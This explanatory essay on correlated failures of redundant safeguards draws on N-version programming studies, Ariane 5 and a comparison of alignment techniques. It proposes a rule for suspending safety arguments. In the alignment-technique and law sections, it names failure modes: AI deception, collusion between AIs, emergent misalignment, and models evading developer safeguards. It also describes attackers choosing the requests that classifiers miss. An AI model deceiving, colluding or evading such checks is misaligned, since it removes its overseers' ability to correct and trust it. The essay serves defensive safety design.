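Acceptance is reasonable when the premise is very unlikely to be false, or when the drawbacks of every remedy would outweigh the risk it removes. The developer should then record who accepted the risk and why. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It began tracking such gaps and published its judgment that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, which allowed readers to dispute that judgment.

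### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it works when the first one fails. Building it separately does not guarantee this, as software engineers learned in the 1980s from N-version programming. In this method, several people separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

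*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th, heavily tested version.

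Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where independence predicts less than one, and eight failed together on two tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the specification. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.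 The student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the same mistakes as others.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other problems. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

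Voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that a majority vote of three versions failed about a nineteenth as often as a single version, on average. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold. A developer who asks two teams to build classifiers from one written policy should likewise expect some benefit, but much less than independent failures would give.

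### Why separate work fails on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any copying or contact. Let d(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. This is, in effect, the difficulty of x. If a developer picks two versions at random, both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is therefore the mean of d², while a calculation that assumes independence uses the square of the mean. The two are related by an inequality:

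mean of d² ≥ (mean of d)²

The difference between the two sides is the variance of d, so they are equal only if every input is equally hard. The more the inputs vary in difficulty, the more often separate versions fail together.

Suppose two teams each build a classifier for harmful requests. Nine-tenths of the requests are easy, and each classifier misses 1% of them. The remaining tenth are hard, perhaps because they use rare technical jargon, and each classifier misses 41% of those. Overall, each classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. Both miss the same request with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%. Assuming independence would give 0.25%, about a seventh of the actual figure.

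Both classifiers are more likely to miss a request when an attacker chooses it. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar echoes. But someone trying to misuse a model can learn which requests are hard and send only those, and both classifiers miss 16.8% of them.

Adding versions also reduces failures less than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, single versions fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed. Eckhardt and Lee chose the spread of difficulty across inputs for illustration, because nobody had measured it. On inputs that more than half of all versions get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A developer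 can avoid this by blocking a request whenever any one classifier flags it, but this also blocks more harmless requests.

The inequality applies to versions drawn from one pool, all attempting the same task with no prescribed method. If two safeguards use different methods, requests that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose a classifier misses 9% of one half of the harmful requests and 1% of the other half, while a check of each customer's account history misses 1% of the first half and 9% of the second. Each safeguard misses 5% overall, but only 0.09% of the harmful requests get past both, which is less than the 0.25% that independence would give.

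Engineers call this forced diversity. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system in which one channel measures temperature and the other pressure. Designers must know enough about the hazard to choose the right pair of measurements. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) concluded that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendations.

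Testing can't show that two safeguards fail independently when the claimed risk is very small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the highest levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. A developer who claims a risk of one in ten million therefore needs to argue from the causes of failure, for example by listing everything that both safeguards depend on.

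The same limits apply when the shared premise is a source of evidence, because a second argument may leave the same doubts as the first. For example, a second elicitation method for modules B, C and M would add nothing if it failed whenever the first did.

### A backup with the same software

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its active and reserve guidance units had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a format too small to hold it. The reserve unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle, and the rocket's main computer had no working unit to switch to.

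The software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, and the part that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four because they believed the other three could not get large enough to matter. The project partners had agreed to accept this shared risk, but the board found that the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the decision from outside reviewers, though nobody intended it to.

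Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if a part has broken, because the spare probably still works, but both units that shut themselves down were physically sound. The board criticised a bias throughout the programme towards guarding against random failures, such as a broken part.

Different software in the reserve unit might have saved the rocket, but the requirements given to the supplier left out Ariane 5's flight path and called for a shutdown after any such error, so a second team working from them could have made the same mistake. The European Space Agency chose to strengthen the shared unit. It announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that it would correct the software, stop the units from shutting down on a fault, and test them with realistic flight paths. The board had said that a ground test of this kind would have exposed the problem.

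An AI developer faces the same choice if its classifier and its later review both rely on one written definition of dangerous biology. If the definition omits something, adding another safeguard based on it would not help, so the developer should correct the definition first.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Module M might rest on several techniques for making a model behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked how far such techniques fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

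- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two models argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
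- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

The table gives their verdicts, where "fails" means a non-negligible chance of failure under that condition.

| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
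|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
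| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

A technique fails on cost if developers would be unwilling to accept its expense or the loss in performance. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour in many areas after a model is trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code. Dangerous generalisation means that a model's good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

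AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under the same six of seven conditions, and human feedback fails under five of those six. A developer who already uses human feedback would therefore gain no further protection against these conditions by adding the other two. The three methods share weaknesses partly because they all fit easily into current training methods.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that makes both fail. In their table, representation engineering complements iterated amplification equally well, and no condition makes both representation engineering and Scientist AI fail. They favour debate because Scientist AI and iterated amplification would reduce performance too much for companies to adopt them willingly. To their knowledge, nobody had yet shown debate working in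 a leading general-purpose system, so their preferred pair is also unproven.

The verdicts are the judgement of Dung and Mai, who ran no experiments and call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as safe from both. If the text is right, early deception would defeat both iterated amplification and representation engineering.

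Even a correct table would not give the probability of a joint failure. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to early deception, with one failing in 2% of such cases and the other in 90%. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to apply each technique to copies of one model and count how often both fail in the same situations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* made a similar comparison for models answering questions, but the result can't be applied to alignment techniques.

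Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. If the existing technique fails 5% of the time, adding one that fails independently 20% of the time leaves a 1% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but in 60% of the cases where the existing technique fails, leaves a 3% chance.

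### One strong safeguard or several weaker ones

Diversity also costs money that the developer could spend on improving one safeguard. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are better than one good one, especially where failure is expensive. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, cites the computer scientist Lui Sha's opposite finding that, with limited time and money, one reliable version is almost always better than three.

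Hatton's case depends on voting helping more as the individual versions improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data, the advantage of three versions over one first shrank, then rose to as much as 92-fold. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) reports the opposite trend in a later experiment with 20 versions under six simulated conditions. Voting helped least, by a factor of about two, where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and conclude that it is very hard to tell in advance which trend will apply.

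The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models now write programs so cheaply that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. The lower cost weakens Sha's argument about budgets, but it doesn't make the versions independent. If one model writes them all, they may share more faults than the versions written by 27 students.

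These studies compare several versions doing the same job. Giving each module its own safeguard is different, because the safeguard for module C does not protect module B. As with a shared classifier system, the developer has to choose between fewer failures and fewer joint failures. Suppose the developer has the resources for either one strong safeguard for all three modules, which fails 1% of the time, or three weaker ones, which each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another.

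If one, two and three failures cause 1, 4 and 9 units of damage, as in the earlier example, the expected damage is 0.09 units with the strong safeguard and 0.165 with the separate ones. The strong safeguard is better even though the damage grows quickly with each failure. Separate safeguards are better only if a triple failure does more than about 17 units of damage and the safeguards are truly separate. If all three depended on one overlooked setting that is wrong 1% of the time, there would be at least a 1% chance that all three fail and a 15% chance that at least one does.

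Strengthening the shared safeguard therefore seems the better default where concentrated effort makes it much more reliable. Separate safeguards are justified where a joint failure would be catastrophic. A developer can also combine the two approaches. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe protection systems that pair a complex main channel with a deliberately simple second one. Module B could similarly add a fixed list of questions that the system never answers for unvetted customers. The list would catch less than the classifier, but it would still work if the classifier were badly trained.

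### A rule for suspending modules

Developers can also run two programs to detect a failure instead of outvoting it. Knight and Leveson mention a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An AI developer needs a similar safe state and a rule, agreed in advance, for when to enter it. Staff who have to decide during an incident may be too optimistic, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026.

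Suspending a module means that the developer stops counting it as a reason to believe the model is safe to offer. For the running example, the rule might look like this:

| Shared premise | Trigger | Modules suspended | Immediate step | What restores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | An unexplained transfer of weight files | B, C, M | Block transfers and warn the authorities | Proof that no copy left, or new arguments that allow for a stolen copy |
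| Setting for classifiers and review | A harmful test request that gets an answer and leaves no flag | B, C | Close the affected route | The request fails on every route, and a search of past traffic finds no serious misuse |
| Elicitation | Better prompts raise a score above the level of concern | B, C, M | Treat the model as capable of the harm | New tests in each domain with the better method |
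| Expert panel | A confident forecast that proves badly wrong | B, M | Use the most cautious estimate on the panel | A fresh judgement from people outside the panel |

When a premise fails, the developer uses the register of premises to identify every module that lists it and immediately suspends them all, including those in which nobody has noticed a problem. The developer can then restore them one at a time. Module B may be restored before the classifiers are repaired if the developer can show that the model is unable to help with a weapon, but module C cannot. A module should not be restored just because a quick test went well, for the same reason that nuclear regulators do not trust a surviving generator just because it starts.

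The power to suspend should belong to someone on duty who can act alone, such as a security officer. Lifting a suspension should take longer and involve at least one person who did not approve the module. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether every risk assessment is adequate, so if they also decided whether to lift a suspension, they would be reviewing their own earlier decision.

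Many alarms will be false. Suppose a premise fails in 1% of years, the trigger catches 90% of those failures, and it also goes off in 5% of the years when the premise holds. An alarm then has a 15% chance of being real. If each one took the model offline for weeks, staff would soon look for reasons to ignore them. The immediate step should therefore be less disruptive, such as allowing only vetted customers to use the model for a day while investigators check the premise. If they can't confirm the premise by a fixed deadline, the developer should restrict the model further or withdraw it.

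Suspension is less disruptive when a tested replacement is available. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, and a developer could do the same with classifiers. If its weights are stolen, the developer has no comparable fallback. Suspension then mainly requires it to write new arguments and to stop telling customers and governments that the old ones still hold.

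### What laws and company policies require

In the European Union, developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" whether their safeguards work. This principle covers a shared classifier, but by itself it does not specify what should trigger a review or require developers to reopen every argument that relied on the classifier.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A recall would be much less targeted than suspending a module, since it removes the model for every use.

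California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A broken safeguard counts only if it leads to one of these. Anthropic's eleven months of unscreened contractor traffic, with no known harm, would not seem to qualify.

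Developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and publish a report before they release or modify a model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Neither duty suits a shared safeguard well, because a wrong setting can disable a classifier without anyone modifying the model, and it can last for most of a year between reviews. *SB 53* also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could alert the state to a weakness in module M, but only if the developer's own assessment has found it.

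Anthropic's company policy has some of the necessary parts. Since February 2026, its risk reports have covered all its deployed models together, so one report can trace a failure across several kinds of harm. A revision in April made clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it, but this does not oblige the company to pause. A revision in May refined how the company updates its assessment of an individual model between regular reports, but such an update could leave out other models that depend on the same safeguard.

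The gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic closed in April 2026, and the corrected risk rating appeared in August. A suspension rule would have required Anthropic to decide in April which other arguments had relied on the same setting.
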